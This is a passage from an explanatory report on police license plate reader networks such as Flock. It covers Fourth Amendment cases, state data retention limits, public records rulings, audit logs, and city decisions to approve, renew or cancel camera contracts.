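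The Ninth Circuit held that Yang had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of an overdue rental car. The rental company had tried to disable the car remotely, and Yang had no evidence that it usually let customers keep cars late. The same court had earlier protected a late renter in United States v. Henderson, where the company routinely tolerated late returns and charged for them. The court in Yang's case did not decide whether a renter could object to plate reads made before the car was due back.

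Yang's lawyers argued that these rental cases were about property, while his claim was about his movements. That argument is stronger now that Kagan, in Chatrie, has repeated the Court's earlier statement that "privacy interests do not rise or fall with property rights". A visit to a clinic is just as private in an overdue car. But a rental company has good reason to find a car it wants back, and a customer who keeps it can't expect the company to stop looking.

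A customer whose rental is still current is in a much better position. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes Kyle's car as a rental, and she won. But if she had rented the car for less than a month, some of the 50 or so sightings would have shown other customers' trips, and she could hardly claim those as her own movements.

Borrowers probably have the same protection as owners while they drive with permission. In Byrd, the Court held that a driver could object to the search of a rental car even though the rental agreement didn't list him, as long as he had the car lawfully. Byrd involved a trunk search, so courts would have to extend it to location records. An owner who had lent out the car would have a harder time objecting, because the reads would show the borrower's movements.

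### Residents who want the cameras off

A defendant who wins a motion to suppress keeps evidence out of one trial. Residents who want to stop the cameras need an injunction (a court order against the city), and must first show that the cameras have injured them or soon will.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia let two drivers sue the City of Norfolk over the recording itself, because the cameras had photographed them hundreds of times and would keep doing so. The city had argued that the drivers had suffered no injury, since police could learn about their movements only by looking up their plates and had never done so. Judge Davis relied on a Fourth Circuit decision that let the Wikimedia Foundation challenge the National Security Agency's copying of its internet messages without showing that anyone had read them. But he did not let the drivers challenge lookups,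 because they conceded that they did not expect police to look them up.

Residents can therefore sue over the recording but may be unable to sue over the queries, even though courts are less likely to call the recording a search than to restrict the queries. Residents may sometimes be able to challenge queries too, since the Fourth Circuit in the Baltimore case let them challenge police access to stored images after the planes had stopped flying.

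Even someone whom police have looked up may not get an injunction. In City of Los Angeles v. Lyons (1983), the Supreme Court refused to let a man whom police had choked seek an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that they were likely to choke him again. A woman whose former partner tracked her through Flock could seek damages for those queries, but to get an injunction against future ones, she would have to show a real threat that officers would look her up again.

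The Seventh Circuit may address residents' suits before the Fourth does. In September 2026 it was preparing to take up a challenge to Illinois's plate readers, according to *Chicago appeals court to weigh in on fate of IL license plate* (Bilyk, 2026). The trial judge in that case had also let drivers challenge the photographs but not the queries, and then ruled that taking the photographs was not a search.

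## How long plate records may be kept

While the appeals are pending, the retention period (how long a department or its vendor keeps each plate record) limits how far back police can look more than the Fourth Amendment does. If Flock deletes a record after 30 days, officers, hackers and courts can no longer get it from the database.

The retention period normally applies only to reads that nobody has singled out. Police can save a read as evidence until the case ends, and outside agencies can keep what their searches found. Audit logs need to be kept longer than the reads, because misuse is often discovered late. In 2026, Georgia agents accused an officer of improper searches going back to 2024, and by then the reads from those searches had probably been deleted from the database.

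### From three minutes to no limit

New Hampshire has the strictest rule. Police there must delete a read within three minutes unless it led to an arrest, a citation or protective custody, or matched a broadcast about a missing or wanted person. Officers can still receive alerts, but they have almost no past reads to search.

Most limits are much longer. In 2025, lawmakers in at least 16 states introduced bills on plate readers, but only Arkansas, Idaho and Virginia enacted laws, according to Virginia Mercury's *Virginia is 1 of just 3 states that passed license plate reader* (2025). Virginia chose 21 days, although its governor had asked for 30, according to the trucking magazine Land Line (2025). North Carolina allows 90 days, according to EFF's list of state laws. Vermont allows 18 months, and a court can add up to 90 days, under Vermont Statutes' *Preservation of data* (2022). Florida's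 legislature told the state's Department of State to set a maximum, according to Florida Statutes' *Automated license plate recognition systems*.

Where the state sets no limit, the department chooses one in its policy or vendor contract. Flock's usual default is 30 days. California requires local police to publish their retention period but doesn't cap it. State senator Sabrina Cervantes says most plate data stays in databases for a long time, "often up to five years" (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1013*, 2026). According to the same analysis, the state auditor examined four California agencies in 2020 and found that they hadn't considered how they used the data when they decided how long to keep it.

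| Rule | Limit on ordinary reads | What police can keep longer |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes | Reads that led to an arrest or matched certain broadcasts |
| Virginia | 21 days | Reads for an ongoing investigation or court case |
| Washington | 21 days | Reads under a court order or needed as evidence of listed crimes |
| Flock's default | 30 days | Anything officers have downloaded |
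| California Highway Patrol | 60 days | Evidence, and reads for any felony investigation |
| North Carolina | 90 days | Reads named in a written preservation request |
| Vermont | 18 months | Reads covered by a court extension |
| California local police | None in state law | Whatever department policy allows |

North Carolina's exception is unusually precise. *Article 3D* of the state's General Statutes requires a preservation request to name the camera, the plate, the dates and the case, and to give specific facts showing why the reads matter. The reads may then be kept for a year, but a new request restarts the period, so police could keep them indefinitely by renewing on time.

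### How much a shorter period removes

A city with 176 cameras, as many as Norfolk has, would add 880,000 reads a day if each camera made 5,000, slightly below Flock's national average. After the first full retention period, the network would delete as many reads each day as it added, so the total would stay level. The table also shows what the database would hold on a driver the cameras record 3.5 times a day, like Lee Schmidt in Norfolk.

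| Retention period | Reads in the database | Reads of one regular driver | Weekly appointments covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 1,800 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 7 days | 6.2 million | 25 | 1 |
| 21 days | 18.5 million | 74 | 3 |
| 30 days | 26.4 million | 105 | 4 |
| 90 days | 79.2 million | 315 | 13 |
| 18 months | 482 million | 1,900 | 78 |
| 5 years | 1.6 billion | 6,400 | 260 |

Cutting retention from 30 days to 21 removes 30% of the reads but leaves drivers' routines almost as exposed. Seeing a car parked near the same church on three Sundays reveals nearly as much as seeing it there on four. With only seven days of reads, an officer would see one visit and couldn't tell whether it was a habit. If every camera that recorded Melisa Kyle's car had deleted its reads after 21 days, the Oklahoma deputy would still have found about 35 of the 50 or so sightings. A judge who objects to searching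 a month of travel might well object to searching three weeks of it.

### California's failed bills and Washington's law

California's legislature passed a default 60-day limit on keeping plate records in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on October 1. In his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025), he argued that police might not realize they needed a record until after it was deleted, particularly in cold cases. He also objected to the limits on sharing and the cost of state audits.

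Old reads can help solve cold cases, but that argument would rule out any limit, since a read that seems useless on day 60 could help solve a murder on day 600. California has also limited its highway patrol to keeping reads for 60 days. That rule is easier to work with than the vetoed bill might have been, because it lets the patrol keep reads longer for any felony under investigation.

Cervantes tried again in 2026 with a bill that would have made agencies delete reads after 30 days unless they matched a hot list or belonged to an active case. Before the final vote, lawmakers replaced deletion with an "archive". After 60 days, police would have needed a warrant to search the reads, except for an active investigation or a vehicle they were looking for. The California State Sheriffs' Association opposed even this version, and the Assembly's majority leader stopped the bill on August 31, the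 last day of the session, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026).

The archive was a reasonable compromise between detectives and drivers. It would have kept plate reads for cold cases and required a judge's approval for many searches, however federal courts rule on the Fourth Amendment. But it would still have held records of everyone's movements, which could be exposed if hackers broke in or a later legislature dropped the warrant requirement.

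Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026), which took effect on March 30, requires agencies to delete most reads within 21 days. OPB's *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras* (2026) reports that Flock had begun applying the 21-day period and that the bill's sponsor, Senator Yasmin Trudeau, called it "the strongest bill in the country". The ACLU of Washington described 21 days as a compromise, only marginally shorter than the usual 30, according to the American Immigration Council and IRIS, which track such laws.

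The law has five exceptions. Agencies can keep reads for 30 days for traffic studies, for six months to enforce commercial truck rules, and until shortly after a parking case ends. They can also keep reads under a court order. The broadest exception lets police keep a read for as long as they need it as evidence of a felony, a gross misdemeanor or another listed matter, without asking a judge.

Anyone who willfully keeps reads in violation of the law commits a gross misdemeanor. The law also bars courts from using information obtained through knowing violations of its section on permitted uses, but the 21-day limit is in a different section. A prosecutor might still be able to introduce a read that police should have deleted, if police used it to investigate a crime the law covers.

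### What police lose and what drivers gain

The best argument police have for keeping records longer is that some crimes aren't reported at first. If a hiker finds a body six weeks after a murder, a database that deletes records after 30 days can't show which cars were nearby when it happened. The same applies when a relative takes weeks to report someone missing.

The case for keeping records longer is weaker when police learn of the crime immediately, because they can save the reads from nearby cameras that day. The police in Chatrie waited 25 days to apply for a warrant. If they had been relying on plate reads, they would have lost the evidence under a 21-day limit unless someone had saved it in time.

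But a saved list from one scene doesn't replace the whole database. Detectives who connect several robberies may want to know where the suspect's car was before each one, and they can't save those reads until they know which car to look for. In Sturdivant, the Ohio robbery case, the reads covered six weeks. With a 21-day limit, police who identified the car at the end of the six weeks would have lost the reads from the first three.

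There is little public data on how old reads are when officers use them. Police look at or download only a small part of what the cameras collect, according to MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* (2026), an analysis of the Washington law by a nonprofit that advises local governments. The reads that led police to Jay Yang's rented Yukon and to the New Hampshire shooting suspect's car were about a week old or less. But these are individual successes, and a department that deletes reads after 30 days cannot have successes with older reads to report.

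A California department that keeps plate reads for years could settle much of this by checking how often its officers used reads more than 30 or 60 days old. Washington's agencies will have to report yearly totals of reads, alerts and successful searches, but not the age of the reads they used.

Shorter retention reduces what an officer, a hacker or another government can learn about a driver's past. If a seven-day limit had applied everywhere, the Texas sergeant's month-long search for the woman who had an abortion would have returned only a week of reads. The limit would not necessarily have hidden her, because a recent read is enough to find a car. It also would not have stopped the Braselton police chief, who tracked his former girlfriend on her errands almost in real time. Only limits on who can search, and for what purpose, address that kind of misuse.

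### How police get around the limits

Vermont passed strict rules on plate readers in 2013, and its police have told legislators that they no longer use the technology. VTDigger, a Vermont news site, found in 2026 that Vermont police had been getting plate data from other states. Since 2023, the New England State Police Information Network, a regional intelligence center, had run more than 100 Flock searches for them. About 30 were for the state police, and 15 were for Berlin, a town of 2,800 people with nine full-time officers.

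In one case, an investigator in Hartford, Vermont, was posing online as a 13-year-old girl and trying to identify a man from Massachusetts. The network's analysts added a car to a Flock hot list, and the investigator tracked it for a month through cameras outside Vermont. Police arrested the man when he came to Vermont, and he later pleaded guilty to a federal charge. The car turned out to belong to a relative of his, who was not a known target of the investigation.

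Vermont police say these searches are legal, and the state's law doesn't mention out-of-state networks, which barely existed when legislators wrote it. The searches also didn't exceed Vermont's 18-month limit, since Flock usually deletes reads after 30 days. But they show that a state's rules on collecting and keeping data don't bind its police when another state's cameras supply the reads. New Hampshire's three-minute limit has the same weakness.

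Manchester, Vermont, installed five Flock cameras in 2023. State officials told the town that this complied with the law, partly because the information wasn't stored. The claim about storage is hard to believe, because VTDigger counted millions of searches by outside agencies that included Manchester's cameras before the town cut off their access in March 2026.

Police can also build a long record without breaking any deletion rule. An officer who looks up the same car every three weeks and saves the results has an unbroken history of its movements, even though the database never holds more than 21 days. Saved alerts have the same effect. Washington's limit covers data that an agency collects or has a vendor collect, and willfully keeping data too long is a crime, but the limit can't be enforced against saved copies unless someone finds them.

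Police can also get old reads from commercial databases, because a limit on police records doesn't make a private company delete its own. Washington has blocked this by banning its agencies from buying plate data and requiring a warrant for privately held data.

### Are plate reads public records?

If plate reads are public records, anyone can request them, and a city may have to keep reads it would otherwise delete. Jose Rodriguez, who lives in Oregon, tested this in 2025 by asking several Washington state cities for Flock images from short periods. On May 29, he asked Everett for everything its cameras had recorded during one half hour on May 5. The images were 24 days old, and Flock deletes images after 30 days by default, so there were six days left to save them. Under the 21-day limit that Washington has since adopted, the images would already have been deleted.

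In November 2025, Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski of Skagit County ruled that license-plate images from Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley were public records, according to 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records*. The cities had argued that images they had never opened were not their records. She found that taxpayers had paid for the images, that they served a governmental purpose, and that the public-records law can cover a record a city doesn't possess. Rodriguez, who had requested the images, didn't get them because the system had deleted them after 30 days.

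In February 2026, Judge Joseph Wilson ruled against the city of Everett, finding that Flock camera footage is public record, according to The Herald's *Snohomish County judge rules Flock camera footage is public record* (2026). Everett's attorney had warned that stalkers could request images to learn a victim's routine. Wilson asked why the city should be able to invade everyone's privacy while nobody else could see the result. A Pierce County judge had ruled the other way in December, calling unsaved reads "transitory".

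Everett switched off its 68 cameras the next day. Mayor Cassie Franklin feared that the city would have to hand over "millions of images to anyone who asks", according to The Herald's *Everett temporarily pauses Flock camera network*. If each camera makes 5,000 reads a day and takes the six to 12 pictures per car that 404 Media reports, Everett would produce two to four million images daily. The half hour Rodriguez requested would include roughly 40,000 to 85,000. The mayor's number was therefore realistic for a request covering a full day, but too high for Rodriguez's.

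The danger to individuals was more serious than the workload. In InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers*, Spokane County Sheriff John Nowels described a violent man who knows what car his former partner drives and requests every read of it from the past month. A city would struggle to screen out such requests, because a requester can hide his motive. But the example also supports keeping fewer reads, because an officer with a login can already run the same search.

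The new Washington law exempted plate reads from public disclosure, except for research that doesn't identify anyone. Everett turned its cameras back on in April and settled with Rodriguez for $25,000 in June, according to The Herald's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026). Spokane and Pierce counties shut theirs down, according to MyNorthwest's *Stanwood reactivates Flock cameras*.

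It is less clear whether the exemption applies to requests people had already made. MRSC's legal consultant Sarah Doar thinks it does, because the state's supreme court allowed an earlier exemption to block a pending request. But a Skagit County judge ordered Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley to fulfill Rodriguez's request, reasoning that the law didn't cancel it retroactively, according to Cascadia Daily News' *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*. The order may have little effect if the images no longer exist.

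Other states made the same choice before Washington did. Kansas, Florida, Georgia, Maryland and Tennessee exclude plate data from disclosure, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Use and Disclosure of Automated License Plate Recognition System Data* (2024), and North Carolina treats it as confidential.

Doar reads Washington's disclosure exemption as still covering a plate read that is copied into an email or case file, but agencies must release the rest of the document. Doar is unsure whether the exemption also covers an officer's own written description of what a camera recorded. Audit logs are only partly exempt. Agencies must keep them for two years and partly black out plate numbers before releasing them, so a resident could learn that an officer ran 600 searches but not where cameras had recorded the cars searched for.

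## Who approves and audits the cameras

Tempe, Arizona, audited its police officers' use of Flock cameras every month and found no misuse, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 the city turned the cameras off anyway and said it would not look for another supplier. An audit can show whether officers follow the rules, but someone still has to decide whether the city should have the cameras and what the rules should be, ideally before any are installed. Often the police buy the cameras first, and elected officials ask questions only after residents complain.

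### Approval before the purchase

A small order of cameras may not need a council vote. At Flock's usual price, the three cameras in Elkton, Virginia, would cost $9,000 a year. They had been up for about two years when a resident, Zachary Caudle, noticed them and wondered why nobody in town seemed to know about them, according to WVTF's *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back* (2026). Caudle filed public-records requests and brought more than 70 residents to a council meeting in July 2026. The council voted unanimously to drop Flock.

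Price is a poor measure of how much data a camera exposes. Bridgewater, another small Virginia town, would pay about $15,000 a year for its five cameras at the same rate. WVTF's *A small Virginia town de-Flocks* (2026) reports that police around the country searched the town's data nearly 7 million times in 12 months. Most were probably nationwide searches that also covered thousands of other places, so few would have concerned anyone in Bridgewater. The town's police chief had signed the contract that made these searches possible.

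Officials may also approve far fewer cameras than the city ends up with. In Albany, New York, a contracting board approved Flock's bid, and the city bought ten fixed cameras and three mobile readers for $47,000, plus $40,500 a year for the next two years. By September 2026 Albany had at least 66 Flock cameras, according to WAMC's *Presence of Flock cameras grows in Albany amid nationwide debate* (2026). If all 66 are plate readers at the usual price, they cost about $198,000 a year. "I'm going to go with whatever our chief says," Tom Hoey, who chairs the council's public safety committee, told WAMC.

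Flock claimed in its bid that crime fell 60% in cities that adopted its cameras. The company cited a police study from Cobb County, Georgia, but did not include it in the bid. The study found drops of that size in car break-ins and non-residential burglaries, but car theft fell by 13% and theft overall by 6%.

Some cities have surveillance ordinances that require a public vote on new surveillance technology regardless of its price, usually along with a written use policy and a yearly report. An outside body can also review proposals before the vote. In March 2026, Berkeley's Police Accountability Board reviewed Flock proposals for a video-sharing program, a fixed-camera policy, and drones together. Combined with the city's existing plate readers, the three proposals would have made Flock the supplier of all the department's active surveillance equipment. A council could easily have missed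 that if it had considered each proposal separately.

In September 2026, El Paso, Texas, adopted the most important part of such an ordinance, a requirement that the city council approve any new cameras. The council also shut down the city's 150 existing cameras (Institute for Justice, 2026).

Fresno's process for approving its Axon contract was better than most because it included a long public debate and requires a second vote, on rules for the plate readers. DeFlock The USA's *Fresno Keeps License Plate Cameras, Switches Vendors* (2026) warns that this requirement could prove to be only "a procedural footnote". The concern is fair because the council will vote on the rules after committing to the contract.

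Residents who opposed the cameras in Fresno lost, but even a fair process can end in approval. In Irmo, South Carolina, the council voted for 22 more cameras after hearing residents' objections, according to 404 Media's *What Happened When Flock Came to My Town*. That will bring the total to 33 in a town of about 12,000 people.

Officials can also limit or ignore public comment. Norfolk's council voted in August 2026 to restrict repetitive comments and mentioned the Flock opponents who kept appearing. 404 Media's *You Will Not Speak on Flock Tonight* describes a county commissioner who refused to let opponents speak about the cameras. At William & Mary in Virginia, nearly 90% of the students who voted in a March referendum wanted the university's ten cameras removed. The university kept them, and its president, Katherine Rowe, cited violence around the country.

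### Troy's state of emergency

Police in Troy, New York, started a pilot program in 2021 and expanded it to 26 cameras. The city council says nobody consulted it about installing them, according to Jalopnik's *Flock License Plate Readers Drive Small Town Into A State Of Emergency*, which summarizes a Washington Post report. In March 2026, after more than 100 residents spoke against the cameras, the council put off a vote on extending the $78,000-a-year contract, which then renewed automatically at the end of the month.

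Council president Sue Steele argued that the renewal was invalid because city leaders hadn't had enough notice, and said the council would direct the city auditor not to pay. On April 1 Mayor Carmella Mantello declared a public safety emergency to keep the cameras funded. She argued that Flock could remove the cameras and still hold the city liable for the money (Shrestha, 2026, *Troy mayor declares public safety emergency amid Flock camera debate*).

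That was a reasonable worry, since the contract may well have been valid. But the charter passage Shrestha quotes lets a mayor "summon, deputize, and employ" people for protective measures, which seems an odd basis for paying a subscription. The council sued to overturn the declaration, and the case was still open in September.

That month the council voted 7–0 for a law that would let it cancel emergency declarations, including the one already in effect (WAMC, *Troy City Council limits mayor's emergency powers after Flock dispute*, 2026). In October Mantello vetoed a separate law restricting plate readers, arguing that it would make crimes harder to solve. The council overrode the veto (WAMC, *Troy council overrides mayor's license plate camera law veto*, 2026) and so set rules for the cameras five years after the pilot began.

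### What an audit log records

An audit log records who ran each query, when, and the reason they gave. The copies Troy's police gave the council also listed the type of incident, the period searched, any filters and the number of networks covered, according to WAMC's *Rollout of Troy Flock camera audit leads to arguments, accusations* (2026).

The reason officers give for a search is often the least useful part of the record. The Virginia Center for Investigative Journalism examined 200,000 search records from nearly 150 Virginia agencies, dated July to October 2025, according to the Virginia Coalition for Open Government. A state law that took effect that July requires agencies to report the specific purposes of their queries and the offenses involved. Yet officers often entered only "investigation", "inv", "CJ" or "T", according to WVTF's *Virginia police often search ALPR surveillance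 data for vague reasons* (2026).

"Investigation" as the reason for a search could mean a murder case, a favor for an immigration agent or an attempt to find a former girlfriend's car. Even a more specific reason, such as "shoplifting", is hard to verify without a case number to check against the file.

The public usually sees less of the search logs than the police do. Logs released by Bridgewater and Mecklenburg County, Virginia, omitted plate numbers and vehicle types, according to WVTF (2025). Omitting plate numbers protects drivers, but it also hides repeated searches for the same car, which are among the best signs of stalking. A department could solve this by replacing each plate number with a code that stays the same throughout the log.

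Cost is another obstacle. The sheriff's office in James City County, Virginia, quoted more than $73,000 for its logs, based on about 3,300 hours of work, according to Stop Flock's *In Virginia, Public Information Has a Price*. Other agencies charged nothing, and Troy's police supplied two months of searches in two spreadsheets.

### Who reads the logs

Police departments mostly review their own logs, on very different schedules. Fairfax County police in Virginia say they audit every search and use AI tools to pick out unusual ones. The revised policy in Troy, New York, provides for a yearly audit for the mayor and council, according to Police1's *N.Y. mayor’s emergency order to keep ALPR program active*.

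A reviewer who checks only a small sample will probably miss occasional misuse. Troy's police ran 826 searches in 60 days, or about 5,000 a year. If ten of those were improper and a supervisor checked 50 at random, the supervisor would have about a 10% chance of picking any of the ten. If 600 were improper, as many as the Braselton police chief ran, the supervisor would probably pick about six, but those six might look ordinary if the only reason logged was "investigation". Software that flags repeated searches for one car is much better suited to finding improper searches like these.

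Outside audits are more independent but cost money. Dayton, Ohio, spent $30,000 on one, the yearly cost of ten cameras. 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reports that the city had shared data for immigration enforcement, apparently by accident. Sommer (2026) reports that two city officials blamed a culture that "treats oversight as an obstacle rather than an obligation".

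States can also check how police use the cameras, but they need departments to cooperate. A survey by Virginia's Crime Commission found that some police departments weren't following the state's new plate-reader law, and some agencies didn't respond, according to the Augusta Free Press article *Virginia police not following new law for use of Flock ALPR cameras*. The commission planned to write to those agencies and survey them again.

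### Troy's audit of 826 searches

Troy's council had proposed deleting plate reads after 48 hours instead of 30 days. It agreed to wait while police audited their own use of the cameras for 60 days. Police reported 826 searches in 81 cases, and gave details of the 30 cases that led to an investigation, an arrest or the recovery of property. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of a 48-hour limit on those 30 cases.

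| Cases | When police searched | Would 48 hours of reads have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Within two days of the incident | Yes, or very nearly |
| 7 | More than two days after it, although someone had reported it within two | Only if police had searched sooner |
| 1 | More than a year after it, but for the previous day's reads | Yes |
| 1 | After a report that came three days late | No |
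| 3 | For the previous 30 days of reads | Only in part |

Under a 48-hour limit, police would still have had the reads they used in about 19 of the 30 cases, and perhaps in 26 if they had always searched promptly. They would have lacked those reads in at least four cases even with prompt searches. This is better evidence on retention than most cities have. WAMC's *Flock audit convo marks progress* (2026) reports that police also told the council that seven days was too short, and that Flock plans to introduce a seven-day limit by January 1, 2027.

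Council member Noreen McKee asked for the reporting dates and outcomes of the other 51 cases. Police Chief Dan DeWolf refused, saying the council already had the data. Mantello said council members had been "too lazy" to review it all.

The audit can't show how many of the 30 cases police would have solved without the cameras. Officers said it would be "cumbersome" to trace the cameras' contribution, partly because the officer who runs a search may not be the one who closes the case. The audit also offers little support for DeWolf's conclusion that the data showed the cameras were a very useful deterrent, because a search log doesn't record crimes that people decided not to commit.

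The files also did little to help the council find misuse. WAMC's list of their contents includes neither the officer's name nor the plate number. Council members needed both to see whether one officer kept looking up the same car.

### What transparency pages leave out

A department's transparency page typically gives totals, such as the number of cameras and recent searches, its retention period and sometimes a list of agencies with access. It seldom shows how often alerts were wrong or what the searches led to. The Troy proposal would have required a yearly public audit of how many plates each camera recorded, how many matched a hot list and how many of those matches were mistakes, according to WAMC (2026). Washington, D.C., won't say how it uses its cameras, according to NOTUS's *D.C. Won’t Say How It’s Using Its Flock Cameras*.

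Drivers also can't learn from these totals what police know about them. Melissa Corrigan, an activist in Norfolk, had to file a records request to learn that the city's cameras had photographed her car more than 100 times in three days in February 2026. The records showed the car's roof rack and window stickers, and the location of every camera it had passed. The city told Corrigan that nobody had searched specifically for her plate, but she had no easy way to check because police don't notify drivers when they look up their plates.

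### Asking the vendor for answers

When William & Mary's police chief, Don Butler, asked Flock about data sharing, he got only talking points. He had told the company he was "trying to be transparent" with people who didn't want the cameras. One of the scripted answers addressed whether hackers had breached Flock, according to Falayi. Butler could have answered much of the data-sharing question himself by publishing the list of agencies with access.

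Local officials had trouble getting answers too. In June 2025, two years after the cameras went up in Alexandria, Virginia, Mayor Alyia Gaskin was still trying to find out how many the city had and whether federal agencies could search their data. She wrote that colleagues had asked and received no reply. When Bridgewater's town manager sent the Virginia State Police questions about data deletion and misuse, a spokesperson told him to ask the town's own police chief.

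Soyfer told Falayi that police often vet the cameras by reading the vendor's marketing and talking to another department that uses them. Flock also trains police to persuade councils. In one document, it advises them to "spend less time defending the technology's capabilities" and more time on local needs. A company can properly help its customers make their case, but a council that hears a case prepared this way may think it is getting the department's independent judgment.

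Even state oversight can depend on the vendor. Virginia State Police's *ALPR Reporting Requirements* (2026) tells departments to fill in a quarterly form with data from their vendor. Since July 2026, the Code of Virginia has also required contracts to make the audit trail the department's property. That should make it easier for departments to have an outside auditor check the vendor's figures against their logs.

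### The case for the present safeguards

Police argue that they already have rules, logs and criminal penalties. One Virginia official told WVTF that an officer who searched without a reason would face a misdemeanor charge "without exception" (*Flock camera opposition attracts Valley residents across political spectrum*, 2026). Mantello agreed that oversight was necessary but thought regular police audits and public reporting were enough.

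Their best evidence comes from Georgia, where internal audits in 2026 led to arrests and firings. Police are also often in the best position to judge whether a search made sense, because they know the case. Extra restrictions can also harm people. Mayor Deanna Reed of Harrisonburg, Virginia, recalled that the city's Flock cameras had found her uncle, who had dementia, after he drove four hours from home. The city still decided to end its Flock contract.

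Internal audits work only if a department wants to find misuse. DeWolf said his department didn't know of anyone the cameras had harmed. That is weak reassurance, because people whom officers look up improperly usually never find out, so they can't complain. An outside reviewer with access to complete logs could test the claim while the department kept using the cameras.

### Canceling, renewing and letting contracts lapse

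A council that never approved the cameras can still refuse to keep paying for them. The Institute for Justice counted 284 local governments that canceled or declined to renew plate-reader contracts between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. An earlier count, in Carter's *Flock sees controversial camera contracts canceled in 23 states* (2026), was roughly 98 cities since 2021.

The institute's total excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed vendors. It is slightly too high because the list includes Newburgh, New York, twice. The total is only about 5% of the more than 6,000 communities that Flock says use its plate readers. San Diego has since joined the cities leaving, after its council voted to shut off its network of 500 cameras, according to DeFlock The USA's *San Diego Pulls the Plug on 500 License Plate Cameras* (2026).

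Some cities cancelled for reasons other than privacy. Hewitt, Texas, lost its state funding, and two Florida cities cancelled after the state barred cameras from its rights of way. In Richmond, Virginia, the mayor said the cameras had become "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using them. If more cities reason that way, the network effect that helped Flock grow could speed up its loss of customers.

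Police chiefs and sheriffs often make these decisions themselves, as they did in at least eight of the 30 cancellations that the institute lists for October. In Arvada, Colorado, the chief said the department's job included "maintaining public trust". If a chief could sign a contract without a council vote, the next chief may be able to restore it just as easily.

Local governments can't always end a camera program quickly. Chesterfield County, Virginia, has a contract that runs through 2029, according to The Richmonder's *Catching up* (2026). In Minnesota, cameras stayed active after cities canceled them, amid disputes over their removal, according to Charles (2026), in *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them*. Dayton covered its cameras with trash bags, a crude safeguard but one residents can see, partly because police weren't sure whether the cameras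 were still recording. St. Clair Shores, Michigan, chose to cover its cameras for six months while officials reconsidered the contract, according to Ulcinaite (2026), in *St. Clair Shores pauses Flock camera program amid privacy concerns*.

Other councils stayed with Flock. Cleveland's council approved a renewal in July 2026 (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Warily Approves Flock Safety Renewal*). In Sugar Hill, Georgia, the mayor broke a tie to keep the city's two cameras. Dunwoody, near Atlanta, renewed even after learning that Flock sales staff had accessed local video cameras, including one in a children's gymnastics room, to demonstrate the product to other police departments. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* reports that Flock confirmed the access but disputed how critics described it.

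Los Angeles police let their Flock contract expire in July 2026 while they sought stronger protections for the city's data, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). Few cities have as much bargaining power, but even a small one has more before a renewal than after it, provided someone knows when the deadline is.

### Whether a new vendor helps

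Barbara Buffaloe, the mayor of Columbia, Missouri, wants a better alternative to Flock, according to DeFlock The USA's *Columbia's Mayor Wants Better Than Flock. What Does That Mean?* (2026). A new company could offer better security, clearer contract terms or a smaller sharing network. For example, when Fresno moves to Axon, its plate reads will no longer go into Flock's national database.

The new cameras will still record everyone who drives past, and the same officers will search the records. An officer can use any brand to track a former partner. A vague reason for a search is no more informative in Axon's log than in Flock's, and a council that relied on Flock for answers could easily come to rely on Axon instead.

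Some councils have therefore rejected other companies' plate readers as well as Flock's. Englewood, Colorado, canceled its Flock contract and turned down Axon cameras at the same time. Albany, California, voted against Motorola readers three days before its Flock contract expired. Bridgewater agreed not to replace its cameras with any other plate-reader system.

Cities that want to keep plate readers can limit their use by ordinance, and a broadly worded ordinance would cover every supplier. In November 2026 the city council in New Bedford, Massachusetts, voted 8–3 to override the mayor's veto and ban city use of Flock's readers, according to Focal News' *New Bedford City Council Overrides Mayor's Veto, Bans Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026). If the ordinance names only Flock, the city could still buy plate readers from Axon.
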